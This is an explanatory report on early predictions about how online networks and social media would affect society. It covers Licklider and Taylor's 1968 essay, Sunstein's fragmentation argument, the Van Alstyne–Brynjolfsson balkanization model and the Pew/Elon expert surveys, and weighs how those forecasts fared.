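# Predictions about the social effects of social media, 1968 to 2026, and how they fared

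## The early promise, 1968 to 1995, and how such forecasts can be checked

Social media are online services such as Facebook, YouTube and X, where users publish material and see what others publish. They grew out of older computer networks: the Arpanet, which began linking American research sites in 1969, the bulletin boards and discussion groups of the next two decades, and the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee built at the CERN laboratory in Geneva in 1990. People were predicting how such networks would affect society before most of the networks existed. These predictions are social-effect forecasts, which concern how a technology will change people's relations, beliefs or institutions, not whether it will work or sell.

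Two forecasts recur from the late 1960s to the mid-1990s. The exposure forecast was that people who used networks would meet more varied ideas than they would have otherwise. Researchers now use the term "exposure diversity" for the variety of sources and viewpoints a person actually sees. The niche forecast was that people with an interest, condition or identity too rare to sustain a local group would find each other online and form niche communities. Writers often made both forecasts together, but it helps to keep them separate because they rest on different assumptions and either can fail while the other holds.

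### The promise as its authors put it

Licklider and Taylor, who had each run the computing office of the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, gave an unusually full early statement of both in *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968). The paper starts from a project meeting they had attended, where everyone shared outlines and files on screens. They reported that the group did in two days what might normally have taken a week. All the participants sat in one room, but Licklider and Taylor thought the meeting would have gone just as well if the participants had been thousands of miles apart.

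They then turned to society at large. Their niche forecast was that online communities would be "not of common location, but of common interest", and that people online would be happier because shared interests and goals, rather than "accidents of proximity", would decide whom they dealt with most. Their exposure forecast, a few lines later, was that "the whole world of information, with all its fields and disciplines" would be open to anyone who could afford a console. The evidence was thin. Perhaps half a dozen interactive computer communities existed, and the leading ones had served about a thousand people, many of them prominent computer researchers. Such people might well enjoy wandering through all fields and disciplines, but it was a guess that everyone else would too.

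The same essay describes a filter called OLIVER, an acronym chosen to honor the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge. Each user would have one, a set of programs that would take notes on what its owner read and bought, keep track of whose standing the owner respected, and shield the owner "from the demanding world". Licklider and Taylor saw no conflict between this filter and the open world of information. The danger they saw was unequal access. They thought the effect on society would be good or bad depending mainly on whether being online was "a privilege or a right".

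By 1993 online communities existed, and Howard Rheingold belonged to one, the WELL, a conferencing system based in the San Francisco Bay Area. Rheingold (1993), in *A Slice of Life in My Virtual Community*, defined a virtual community as a group whose members talk to each other through bulletin boards and networks, whether or not they ever meet in person. His book of the same year, *The Virtual Community* (1993), explains the mechanism behind the niche forecast. Offline, people search among neighbors, colleagues and acquaintances and then discover what they have in common, while online they can go straight to a discussion of a subject they care about and get to know the people there. Rheingold thought people whose disabilities made it hard to form new friendships had a great deal to gain, because others would encounter their thoughts before seeing them. He also had reservations about online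 communities, and titled the book's last chapter "Disinformocracy".

In a 1995 book chapter, James Keller of Harvard predicted that networks would let people meet regardless of where they lived, so scattered ethnic, economic and political groups would find it easier to organize around their common interests. Elon University later logged it in a database of early internet predictions.

Nicholas Negroponte, who directed the MIT Media Lab, published *Being Digital* in 1995. He expected users to program software agents that would search the network for whatever interested them and assemble a personalized newspaper, which he called the Daily Me. He also expected the network to bring different groups of people together. In statements collected by Book and Frontani in *Forecasting the Internet*, he described it as "creating a new, global social fabric" and suggested that opening the experience of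 30 million retired Americans to the young "could close the generation gap with a few keystrokes". The novelist Michael Crichton wanted a similar device that would give him twelve top stories of his own choosing, and wondered how a newspaper or the evening news could compete. Such a device would not have to narrow what people read, since they could ask it for columnists they disagree with, but they would have to want to read them.

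John Perry Barlow, a Wyoming cattle rancher and lyricist for the Grateful Dead, had helped found the Electronic Frontier Foundation to defend freedom online. In February 1996 he issued *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, which told governments to keep out of a world where anyone "may express his or her beliefs, no matter how singular". The line implies both forecasts, because if anyone can voice an unusual belief online, anyone can also come across it. Book and Frontani record that Barlow had predicted in the preceding years that the free exchange of ideas would produce a better informed electorate.

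### The reasoning they shared

None of these writers set the argument out in steps, but a common one can be reconstructed:

1. Distance limits contact. People mostly deal with whoever lives or works nearby, and read what reaches their town.
2. Networks remove distance, so that a stranger abroad costs no more to reach than a neighbor.
3. People will use the wider choice that results.
4. Wider choice means wider exposure.

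Later critics mostly did not dispute the two premises about distance, except over who could get online. They disputed the third and fourth, which are easy to confuse. If a reader in a town with one newspaper gets an internet connection in 1995 and still reads only that newspaper, the third premise has failed. If she instead finds thirty new sources that all agree with her, she has made full use of the wider choice, but the fourth premise has failed.

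Levine's essay *Can the Internet Rescue Democracy?*, from the early 2000s, gives reasons to doubt both. He questioned whether people will use what is available by pointing to the twentieth century, when schools, libraries and cheap print gave Americans access to ever more information while voter turnout fell from about two-thirds of adults in the 1950s and 1960s to under half. This evidence is indirect, since voting is different from reading widely, but it counts against the idea that lack of access was the problem. He questioned whether choice widens exposure by citing Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson, in whose model of balkanization (the splitting of a population into groups that share few members or little information) the result depends on what people want.

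Levine cites a survey from 2000 in which 67 percent of Americans thought it important to get general news, while 28 percent preferred news mostly about their own interests. This appears to support the exposure forecast, but the survey measured stated preferences, which are what people say they want to see rather than what they click on or reply to. Levine suspected that many would get their general news by glancing at the headlines and have their serious discussions about much narrower subjects.

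The niche forecast depends only on the premises about distance and on people with a rare disease or an obscure hobby looking for each other, which they have strong reasons to do. It doesn't depend on the fourth premise. The two forecasts are also in some tension, because the accidents of proximity that Licklider and Taylor were glad to escape are one of the ways people meet those unlike themselves. Time spent online with fellow enthusiasts may leave less time for the neighbors.

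The argument also assumes that readers choose what they see. OLIVER and the Daily Me were both meant to follow their owner's instructions. On a present-day platform, much of what people see arrives in a feed, the stream of posts the platform shows them. The large platforms came to rank these posts, or decide their order, by how much engagement a model predicts each one will get. Engagement usually means recorded actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. The four premises leave out the platform, which has its own interests.

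### Pool's telephone study and 244 predictions about the internet

Retrospective technology assessment is a method for checking old forecasts. Researchers collect predictions made when a technology was new, sort them, and compare them with what happened. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, did this for the telephone in his 1983 book *Forecasting the Telephone*, which covered 186 predictions made over 65 years. He sorted them into four types: how people would use the telephone; how they would use it and how that use would change society; how wide use would change society; and everything else.

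Many of the forecasts Pool collected resemble those of the 1990s. According to Elon University's *1870s – 1940s: Telephone*, people expected the telephone to help democracy, reduce loneliness, build new communities and foster world peace by increasing contact between nations, but also to help criminals. John J. Carty, chief engineer of AT&T, thought a world telephone system would "join all the people of the earth into one brotherhood". Other forecasters thought the telephone would defeat crime. They were mostly journalists and reformers, and none were telephone developers or police experts. Writers in the 1990s knew of the parallel with the telephone and welcomed it. A 1993 article in *Wired*, also in Elon University's database, described the Net as a new form of the telephone network and as "the central agent of change in our sense of community".

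Rayman's magazine article comparing the telephone debate with the one about cyberspace reports the conclusions of Claude Fischer, a historian who studied Americans' telephone habits from the late 1800s into the twentieth century. Fischer held in 1992 that nobody could prove that the social changes predicted for the telephone had occurred. He also held that the telephone "did not radically alter American ways of life", and that Americans used it to pursue their existing ways more vigorously. These two claims are slightly in tension, because if nobody can tell whether the telephone reduced loneliness, for example, it is hard to be sure that it didn't.

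Constance Ledoux Book and Michael Frontani of Elon University applied Pool's method to the internet, working with a group of students and a grant from the Pew Internet & American Life Project. They covered 1993, when the first browser suited to ordinary consumers appeared, to 1995, although some entries in their appendix date from as early as 1990. They searched a press database for predictions about the internet and drew on *The New York Times* and other large newspapers, *Wired*, *Time*, *Newsweek* and *Being Digital*. The team collected 244 statements and recorded who made each one, its subject and which of Pool's types it fitted.

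Book and Frontani grouped the statements under nine themes. Forecasters expected the internet to transform society, the economy and schools, affect the professions, create a smaller world, and give rise to new hardware and software. They thought content would drive its success, its growth would depend on good infrastructure, and security and privacy would be a worry. General statements about society made up the largest group. Pool's telephone forecasters had dwelt on the economics of the service, whereas the internet's forecasters wrote more about the exchange of ideas and a body of knowledge that would grow with every user. Most of those who considered like-minded people meeting online thought it would be good.

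Paul Saffo, a professional forecaster, dissented, saying the Web would deliver "community with vengeance" and that people might find they did not want it. Mitch Kapor, who had founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation with Barlow, also dissented, describing a worst case in which networks fostered addiction to "a new generation of electronic narcotics". But the most common worry about society in the collection is the one from 1968, a division between people with access to information and people without it. Book and Frontani also found that hardly anyone had foreseen how important advertising would become. Esther Dyson came closest when she forecast that creators would give content away to attract attention. Advertising later gave platforms a reason to care how long people stayed.

 

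Book and Frontani declined to grade the predictions because most were in a form that made them "impossible to measure". But in their conclusion they say the forecasters were right, and credit them with foreseeing that the internet would change the flow of information, make society more global and empower special-interest groups. The last is close to the niche forecast. They give no test for any of the three and no verdict on the exposure forecast.

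The sample also leans heavily toward people with a stake in the internet, because *Wired* hired experts to write about experts, and quite often about themselves. Book and Frontani's choice of publications does offer some protection against picking people by how their predictions turned out. Luu, in a later review of futurists' records, avoided that problem by taking his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. According to a passage reprinted in Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* (2005), many people make such predictions because they hope to profit, and others because they believe that foresight leads to better social choices. Pool warned that regulators could delay the good future he expected. A forecast of this kind is partly an argument for a policy, which is a reason to read it carefully but not proof that it is wrong.

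### What a forecast needs before anyone can check it

A technology's effects seem to be harder to predict than the technology itself. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about effects did significantly worse than predictions about the technology. Experts were at best slightly more accurate than non-experts. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reports that judges rated about 80 percent of the computing and communication forecasts in a 1967 set as correct, compared with 50 percent or less in every other field. But success in predicting what computers will do is weak evidence that forecasters can predict their social effects.

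Part of the difference may come from how people word the two kinds of claim. Licklider and Taylor made the technical forecast that processing that cost $5 an hour in 1968 would cost less than 65 cents in six years, but they gave no such figure or date for their forecast of happiness. To be checkable, a forecast of a social effect needs a measurable outcome, a population, a date, and a counterfactual (what would have happened without the technology). The table compares four forecasts with these requirements. One of them, Vinton Cerf's, is about adoption and is included for contrast.

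| Forecast | Outcome | Population | Date | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licklider and Taylor, 1968: life will be happier for the person online | Happiness, which surveys can measure roughly | People online | None | Implied: the same person, with companions chosen by proximity |
| Cerf, 1994: 300 million internet users | A count | The world | End of the decade | None needed |
| Bob Smith, an engineer, in *Wired*: lasting violent conflict between virtual and actual communities | Unclear what would count | None given | 2015 | None |
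| Statement in Elon University's 2004 expert survey: the internet will enlarge social networks and raise trust | Network size and trust | People in general | 2014 | None: the comparison is with the past |

The forecast in the last row uses the past as its baseline, which is a common mistake. According to the statement, which Elon University published with background on the survey, social networks will grow far beyond what has "traditionally been the case". Even if that happened, cheap flights and mobile phones might have enlarged them anyway, and a comparison with the past can't separate those causes from the internet. Nobody can observe a 2014 without the internet, so researchers pay some users to leave a platform and compare them with users who stay, or they compare places that got a service early with places that got it late. These comparisons test narrower claims than the original forecast.

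This report gives most forecasts one of four verdicts. "Borne out" means that the outcome moved in the forecast direction, roughly as far as the forecaster said, and that evidence ties the change to the technology. "Partly borne out" means that the direction was right but the effect was weaker than promised or reached only some people. "Reversed" means that the outcome moved the opposite way, again with evidence that the technology was responsible. "Undecided" covers forecasts too vague to test, outcomes nobody has measured, and cases where good studies conflict. If a study large enough to detect the promised effect finds none, the forecast has failed without reversing, and the report describes the result as "no effect".

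A well-reasoned forecast can still be wrong. In *What Next?*, Etheredge (1997) recalls an example of Pool's with three possible outcomes, two with a probability of 0.3 and one with 0.4. Pool would predict the most likely outcome, but would also predict, with a probability of 0.6, that he was wrong. Few writers from 1968 to 1995 gave probabilities for their forecasts, so readers usually can't tell whether a failed forecast was a reasonable bet or an overconfident one.

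## Early warnings that connection could divide, 1996 to 2001

The exposure forecast assumed that people with a wider choice of contacts and reading would have a wider mix of both. In December 1996, ten months after Barlow's declaration, Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT's Sloan School of Management presented a mathematical model in which this is true only for people with certain tastes. Their conference paper, *Electronic Communities* (1996), won an award. A version of the same title, dated March 1997, contains the full definitions and proofs.

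They accepted the forecast that people with niche interests would find each other online, and noted that particle physicists, wine lovers, Star Trek fans and members of militia groups had already done so. They worried about the time this took from everything else. They quoted a psychologist in Peru who had discovered the psychology bulletin boards and now spent all his free time on them, and argued that this came at the expense of some other community, such as his village.

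### The model

The model has N agents, each of whom starts with knowledge of one of T types. Access (A) is the number of people an agent could reach, and channels (C) is the maximum number of contacts an agent can handle at once. Networks raise A enormously but C much less, because people can only read and talk so fast. By May 1996 the AltaVista search engine had indexed more than 33 million articles and pages, and Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson calculated that someone reading eight hours a day would need over five years to read one month's new listings.

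Each agent has a knowledge profile, a list of how much the agent can draw on for each topic, counting what contacts supply. Suppose the topics are bread, beer and meat. A baker in touch with one brewer and one butcher has the profile (1, 1, 1), while a baker in touch with two other bakers has (3, 0, 0). The similarity of two agents is the cosine of the angle between their profiles:

S = (Pᵢ · Pⱼ) / (‖Pᵢ‖ ‖Pⱼ‖)

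Two people's similarity is 1 when they know about the same topics in the same proportions, and 0 when they have no topic in common. For example, the profiles (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) share only the middle topic and have a similarity of 0.2.

The other main measure is the index of balkanized affiliation. If M(t) is the set of agents with access to knowledge of type t, the index is

β = 1 − [1 / (T(T − 1))] × Σ |M(t) ∩ M(s)|² / (|M(t)| × |M(s)|)

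where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different types. In words: for each pair of communities, square the number of people who belong to both, divide by the product of the two sizes, average the results over all pairs, and subtract from 1. The index is 0 if everyone belongs to every community and 1 if no two communities share a member.

Proposition 1 covers agents with no limit on their channels. Once access is global, each agent connects to everyone, all profiles become identical, and the index falls to 0. This is the global village that the earlier forecasters had more or less assumed.

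Proposition 2 adds the limit on attention. If agents have fewer channels than there are types, and prefer their own type, then moving from local to global access increases balkanization. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson explain the proof as a game in an appendix to the 2005 journal version of *Global Village or Cyber-Balkans?* Agents begin with local connections and then gain access to more agents. They ignore new agents of a different type. But when two agents of the same type discover each other, and neither has already filled all their channels with their own type, each drops a neighbor of another type to make room. Every such swap raises the index.

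A hypothetical example shows how little access this takes. Suppose there are 100 equally common types of people and each person can handle 20 contacts. In a town of 100 people, someone can expect to find about one other person of their type, so their other 19 contacts will be with people unlike them. If they can reach 2,000 people, they can expect to find about 20 of their own type, enough to fill all their contacts.

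### Twelve agents of three types

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson illustrated the propositions with twelve agents, four each of types A, B and C. Their figures for local access fit four neighborhoods of three agents (ABC, ABC, AAB and BCC) in which neighbors share what they know. Nine of the twelve agents then have access to type A, all twelve to type B and nine to type C, so the communities overlap heavily. When access becomes global, the agents regroup by type into three communities of four.

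| Arrangement of the twelve agents | Average similarity | Index of balkanized affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | 0.27 | 1 |
| Four mixed neighborhoods (local access) | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Everyone connected to everyone (no limit on attention) | 1 | 0 |
| Three groups, one per type (global access, limited attention, taste for similar people) | 0.27 | 1 |

Twelve agents make 66 pairs. The 18 pairs of the same type have a similarity of 1 and the other 48 have a similarity of 0, so the average is 18/66, or about 0.27.

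The top and bottom rows of the table are identical, so by these two measures a world of hermits is as balkanized as a world of busy, well-informed specialists, although most people would rather live in the second. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson knew that no single index was enough and defined two more, one for the length of the paths between people and one for how scattered knowledge is. The four measures don't always move together. In one example, knowledge becomes less scattered as the groups separate, because members pool what they know.

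Tools that let people handle more contacts may not solve the problem. Under Proposition 3, extra channels leave the index unchanged if people use them for more contacts of the same type. In the example, each agent gets 50% more channels and uses the extra ones to reach the remaining members of its own group.

Nor does the result need strong preferences, according to Proposition 4. With global access and two channels each, the index is 0.49 if agents are happy to connect with anyone. If they reserve one of the two channels for their own type it is 0.84, and if they reserve both it is 1. For the indifferent case there is a formula for the expected overlap between two agents of different types:

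(C² + 2C) / (C² + 2C + T)

With the 20 contacts and 100 types used above, this comes to 0.81. Each channel that people reserve for their own type lowers the overlap, which falls to zero when they reserve every channel. Severely restricted access has the same effect as having no preference, because people who can reach fewer others than they have time for will connect with whoever is available. This is how distance used to make people's contacts more varied.

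### The condition about tastes

All of this depends on people's tastes being narrower than the surroundings they start from. In a corollary to Proposition 4, Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson stated that greater connectivity reduces balkanization when people have a taste for randomness or diversity. For example, a curious person in a village where everyone farms and votes the same way will meet more variety online than at home. The outcome depends on how concentrated people's preferences are, whether or not they prefer people like themselves. If type A wants to talk only to type B, and type C only to type D, the population still splits into two blocks.

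The model is a conditional forecast, and Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson said they were not predicting balkanization as a certainty. In the abstract of the 2005 version, *Global Village or Cyber-Balkans?*, they wrote that preferences, more than geography or technology, will determine the boundaries of communities. This makes the model hard to refute, because one could attribute wider exposure online to broad tastes and narrower exposure to narrow tastes. Testing it would require measuring the breadth of people's tastes separately and comparing it with the breadth of their offline surroundings. The 1997 paper does neither. It does report that out-of-state and foreign coauthorships in four leading economics journals rose from 4.6 percent in the 1960s to 27.6 percent in the 1990s, which is good evidence that distance had come to matter less. But the increase doesn't show that economists were seeing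 less of other people.

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson also suggested, without proving it, that tastes might narrow with use. Someone who dabbles in politics might find a group devoted to one issue, learn more about it, and then want still more. They noted that people might equally get bored, in which case their interests would broaden again.

They were also undecided whether balkanization would be bad. Oceanographers who conferred over networks wrote more papers and knew more colleagues. But James Watson and Francis Crick needed both zoology and X-ray diffraction to determine the structure of DNA, and nobody can tell in advance which fields will need to be combined. A specialist who stops talking to outsiders suffers only part of the resulting harm, so people choosing freely may specialize more than is good for everyone.

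### Sunstein's argument in *Republic.com*

The warning reached a much larger public in 2001 through *Republic.com*, a book by Cass Sunstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Sunstein's essay *Democracy and the Internet* (2001) sets out the argument step by step, and *Fragmentation and Cybercascades*, an excerpt from the book, gives more detail on its psychology. In the model, people end up with narrower knowledge, but Sunstein thought their opinions would change too.

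Sunstein began with self-selection. New services let people choose in advance what they would see. The website Zatso offered a personal newscast, and the head of the search engine Excite said that about 43 percent of its users had personalized the service. Sunstein used Negroponte's term, the Daily Me, for where this was heading. People who read a city newspaper come across stories they would never have asked for, such as ones about Germany or crime in Los Angeles, and Sunstein thought that democracy depends on such encounters. His concern held even if only some people avoided them, especially because he expected the people most likely to screen out opposing views to be the ones who most needed to hear them.

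He argued that people who select in this way will mostly hear from and talk to those who agree with them. His evidence was that websites with a point of view very often linked to allies and hardly ever to opponents, and that militia and white supremacist groups were recruiting online. This is weak evidence for a claim about citizens in general. Links show what site owners want their readers to see, and readers could always type in another address.

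Sunstein took his next premise from social psychology. Group polarization is the tendency of people who discuss a question to end up with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned toward. He gave two explanations, both with a lot of experimental support. First, members of a group that leans against gun control will hear many arguments against it and only a few weak ones in favor, so anyone open to argument will move further against it. Second, people want the others in the group to think well of them, so they adjust their position once they find out where the group stands. He added that the effect is stronger when members see themselves as sharing an identity, and that merely reading others' views can produce it.

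His last premise, the loss of shared experience, doesn't depend on polarization. When the United States had three television networks, the lead story on the evening news gave many millions of people something in common. With unlimited options there will be fewer such stories. Sunstein thought that people who share few reference points find it harder to see one another as fellow citizens and to work on common problems. He noted that more than half of the ten most popular television programs among African Americans were among the ten least popular with whites. But this also means that audiences had largely separated before the internet could have had much to do with it.

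Sunstein also worried about cascades, in which people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. He thought email and websites would make cascades faster and more common. His most serious example was Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, who came to doubt that HIV causes AIDS after reading websites that denied it. But Mbeki found one of those sites by chance while surfing, so his case shows that the unplanned encounters Sunstein wanted more of can also mislead people.

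Sunstein qualified his argument more than its reputation suggests. He pointed out that group polarization had helped the movements against slavery and for civil rights, and that people who keep quiet in mixed groups can develop their ideas in groups of their own. He also noted that society as a whole might hear a wider range of views even if each person's reading were narrow. He saw the danger in groups that cut themselves off for a long time.

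### The experiments on group polarization

One experiment Sunstein cited was a 1970 study of racial attitudes by the psychologists David Myers and George Bishop. According to io9's *How To Get Public Opinion On Your Side*, they used a questionnaire called the Multifactor Racial Attitude Inventory to divide students into groups by attitude. The groups then held discussions. One question, according to Sunstein, was whether white racism was responsible for the conditions African Americans faced in cities. After the discussion, whites inclined to prejudice gave more negative answers than before, while whites not so inclined gave more positive ones.

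This supports the claim that discussion among like-minded people polarizes them. But Myers and Bishop sorted the participants into like-minded groups themselves, so it can't show whether people online would sort themselves as thoroughly. It also doesn't show whether opinions that shift in a supervised discussion stay shifted once people go home.

The research had begun nine years earlier with James Stoner's master's thesis at MIT, described in *Philippic.com* (Hunter, 2002), a long and hostile review of Sunstein's book. Stoner asked people, first alone and then as a group, to advise on choices such as whether an engineer should leave a secure job for a riskier one with better pay. The groups accepted more risk than their members had on average beforehand, although managers at the time believed that groups were more cautious than individuals. On a few questions, where the stakes were very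 high and other people's interests were involved, discussion made groups more cautious, which is also polarization, though hardly anyone would call it extremism.

### Objections made at the time

Dan Hunter, who taught legal studies at the Wharton School, objected to nearly every step of the argument. Much of the review is about filtering software. Hunter argued that a filter good enough to show people only what they want was close to science fiction, because records of what people buy don't reveal why they bought it. Amazon's records could show that Hunter owned several Hugh Grant films, but not that the screenwriter was the reason. Tastes also change, and a filter trained on old choices will lag behind. Hunter thought the whole argument would fail if filters were only slightly better than the magazines and radio stations people already chose between.

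The technical points were reasonable in 2002, but the conclusion is too strong. Sunstein's premises require only that some people hear mostly from their own side. In Proposition 4, likewise, balkanization rises greatly when agents reserve only half their channels, and people can do that with bookmarks.

Hunter's psychological objections were better. Some researchers held that people tone down their views at first because they don't know where the group stands, and speak freely once they find that others agree. In that case discussion reveals extreme opinions without creating them, and Hunter noted that experiments had not been able to distinguish this explanation from its main rival. The distinction may matter less than it seems, since people who learn that others share their view may be more willing to act on it. Hunter also complained that nobody had yet shown group polarization happening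 online. The closest evidence was an anecdote in *Group polarization*, from June 2001, in which the journalist Alexander Stille described a discussion of *Republic.com* on the conservative website FreeRepublic.com. It began with fairly mild remarks and grew steadily more heated, among people who said they had not read the book and would not. A single thread is weak evidence, though, and many arguments between opponents also grow heated.

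Hunter supported the other side with data from the 2000 General Social Survey. Among people who used the internet for more than ten hours a week, 82 percent would let their local library keep a book on communism, compared with 56 percent of those who used it less. The figures for letting racists hold meetings were 71 and 56 percent. Hunter conceded that this was far from conclusive. Heavy users may well have been younger and better educated, and so more tolerant before they went online. Like the early forecasts, the comparison lacks a counterfactual.

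Two sociologists replied to Sunstein in the magazine *Boston Review*, and both thought ordinary people's lives were less fragmented than he feared. Jacobs, in *Different Media*, looked at what most people did online. Yahoo, AOL and MSN each reached more than 45 percent of the internet audience in March 2001, and their front pages mixed news, services and message boards much as a newspaper would. The typical user was online for about ten hours a month, which left plenty of time to encounter disagreement elsewhere. Jacobs had almost the opposite worry from Sunstein, that the big portals would draw readers away from small outlets such as African American newspapers, where minority arguments had developed. Jacobs's objection to Sunstein was strong in 2001, but it depended on the portals' wide reach and the few hours people spent online, both of which could change.

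In *Shaking Hands*, Schudson argued that people get most of their common experience from daily life, including school, holidays, illness and fast food, and only a modest part from the media. He also doubted that the past had been as open as Sunstein implied. He wrote that a century earlier, Democrats had found it easier to wall themselves off from Republicans, and Protestants from Catholics. This is a fair challenge to the comparison both warnings relied on. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson started their agents in mixed neighborhoods, but if real neighborhoods were already sorted by religion, class or party, people had less variety to lose by going online.

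In an afterword to the paperback, Sunstein accepted that the internet was, on balance, good for democracy. But he kept the argument, reissuing the book in 2007 and again as *#Republic*, which retained most of the earlier text, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Pointing at the Wrong Villain*.

### Who would do the selecting

Sunstein and his critics disagreed about how people would use their power to choose, but they mostly assumed people would have that power. Sunstein, for example, wanted partisan magazines to link to their opponents' websites, and the most popular sites to link to serious material on public issues, which readers would remain free to ignore. In the model, too, agents fill their channels according to their own preferences, and no one else has a stake in whom they contact.

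Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson had noticed software that chose for people, and so had Sunstein. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson wrote that filtering could happen with or without a user's knowledge and consent, and mentioned a new patent on personalized advertisements for cable television. They acknowledged that choices made by others could narrow people's contacts, but left this out of their equations. Sunstein listed TiVo, a television recorder that learned its owner's tastes and suggested programs, as another example of consumers getting what they wanted.

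Neither worked out what would happen if the software belonged to a company that earned more the longer people stayed. Such a company might show people more of what they already like, but it might also show them strangers' infuriating opinions they would never have asked for, because people tend to stop and reply to them. That would increase users' exposure diversity, but not in the way Licklider and Taylor had hoped. To cover this case, the model would need to include the network operator's preferences as well as the user's, and a rule for what happens when they conflict.

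## What experts told surveys between 2004 and 2011

In 2004, Elon University and the Pew Internet & American Life Project, a research group in Washington, began asking people who built, studied or wrote about the internet to react to statements about its future. The statements were about 2014 in the first survey and about 2020 in four more between late 2005 and 2011. The responses can be used to check the common story that the experts of the 2000s all expected the internet to improve social life and were surprised by the harms.

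For the first survey, described in *The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005), Pew emailed just under 1,000 people, starting with well-known figures who had made predictions about the internet in the early 1990s, and encouraged them to forward the invitation. 1,286 people responded, about half of whom had been online since before 1993. They could agree or disagree with a statement, or "challenge" it if they objected to its wording or assumptions, and many added comments.

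### Four statements about 2014

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Disagreed | Challenged | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of zealots will solidify and grow as personal networks flourish online | 48% | 22% | 11% | 19% |
| Civic involvement will increase substantially thanks to the internet | 42% | 29% | 13% | 17% |
| The internet will greatly enlarge social networks, which will enhance trust | 39% | 20% | 27% | 15% |
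| Most people will filter out opposing political views, which will polarize debate further | 32% | 37% | 13% | 18% |

(Some rows add up to 101 because of rounding.)

These answers don't fit the story, because the warning about zealots drew more agreement than either hopeful statement. The most widely accepted statement in the survey was also a warning, with 66 percent expecting at least one devastating attack on the information infrastructure or the power grid within ten years. The second, at 59 percent, predicted that surveillance would grow and lead to arrests.

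The respondents were much less worried about the danger Sunstein had described. Half of them rejected or challenged the statement that most people would filter out opposing views. B. Keith Fulton, a vice president at Verizon, wrote that "crazy folk will find crazy folk" but that the masses would go to trusted sites. Jorge Reina Schement of Penn State expected polarization to continue with the internet's help, but thought a clash of values was causing it.

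Respondents read the statement about extremist groups in different ways, according to their comments in Elon University's *The 2004 Surveys*. Barry Wellman, a sociologist at the University of Toronto, thought the fears exaggerated because the internet was "leaky enough" for other opinions to reach people through friends' emails and search results. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, expected the internet to weaken such groups. Several people who agreed with the statement added that it would be just as true of quilters or peace activists. They were endorsing the niche forecast and objecting only to the survey's choice of example.

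Respondents challenged the statement about trust most often, largely because many accepted its first half but not its second. One expected larger networks but thought spam, phishing and rumors would work against trust. Ben Compaine, a consultant to an MIT program, doubted that people would use the wider choice and expected most to settle on a few sources, as they did with television channels.

On civic involvement, Ken Jarboe of the Athena Alliance, a Washington think tank, pointed out that there would still be only 24 hours in a day, the same limit on attention as in Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's model. Peter Levine, who had earlier doubted that access to information was what citizens lacked, expected membership in formal organizations to keep falling and warned against counting mailing lists as associations.

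### The surveys about 2020

The 742 respondents to the next survey, reported in *The Future of the Internet II* (Anderson and Rainie, 2006), were about as divided. Forty-six percent thought greater transparency would make the world a better place by 2020, while 49 percent disagreed. Fifty-six percent agreed that virtual reality would make many people more productive but leave many others seriously addicted. Denzil Meyers, who ran Widgetwonder, predicted that people would use the technology to find their own cohorts and lose "deeper levels of shared reality" as a result.

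In the 2007–08 survey, experts responded to a statement close to the exposure forecast. It described a 2020 in which people were more tolerant "thanks to wider exposure to others and their views", with less violence, less sectarian strife and fewer hate crimes. According to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet III*, 56 percent of the 578 experts mostly disagreed and 32 percent mostly agreed. Many of the skeptics accepted that exposure would widen but doubted that it would make people more tolerant, a link the early forecasters had rarely spelled out. Jamais Cascio, a futurist, wrote that seeing more of one's enemies often increases hostility, especially if someone controls or manipulates what one sees. Matt Gallivan, an analyst at National Public Radio, compared the forecast to saying that the Prius would reverse global warming.

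The same experts were much more certain about the technology. For example, 77 percent agreed that the mobile phone would be most people's main connection to the internet by 2020. In Elon University's *Experts and analysts assess the future of the internet in a new survey* (2008), Lee Rainie, the director of the Pew project, described "a strong undercurrent of anxiety" about whether people would progress along with their gadgets.

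The very optimistic results come from the survey of December 2009 and January 2010, which used a new format in which respondents chose between two opposite scenarios. Anderson and Rainie (2010), in *The future of social relations*, report that 85 percent of 895 respondents chose the scenario in which they would look back in 2020 on their friendships, marriage and other relationships and see the internet as mostly a positive force. The negative scenario was chosen by 14 percent. But the question was about respondents' own lives, and many of them had made friends or met a spouse online. They could consistently expect the internet to be good for their own friendships and bad for tolerance in general.

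Another pair of scenarios, about intelligence, grew out of a 2008 magazine article, "Is Google Making Us Stupid?", in which the writer Nicholas Carr argued that browsing was eroding the ability to concentrate. Cascio had published a rebuttal. In *Does Google Make Us Stupid?*, Anderson and Rainie report that 76 percent of all respondents chose the scenario in which the internet had made people smarter and Carr was wrong. The 81 percent figure that also circulates covers only the 371 respondents who regularly took part in these surveys. Results like this one probably helped spread the common story. CBS News reported in *Experts Say Google Does Not Make Us Stupid* that an "overwhelming majority" believed the search engine was making people smarter.

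By 2011 the respondents were divided again, at least about companies: 51 percent expected technology firms to protect users from government interference.

### Reading the percentages

None of the surveys used a random sample of experts, as their authors acknowledged. Participants volunteered, often because a colleague had forwarded the invitation, and the mix changed each time. The questions and format also differed between 2008 and 2010, so the pessimistic answer on tolerance in 2008 and the optimistic one on relationships in 2010 don't show that experts had changed their minds.

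The percentages also measure how many respondents agreed with a statement, not how likely they thought it was. If all 1,286 respondents in 2004 had thought the growth of extremist groups 55 percent likely, all of them could have agreed with the statement, whereas none should have if they had thought it 45 percent likely. The actual figure of 48 percent could have come from people who were unsure or from two opposing camps that were each certain.

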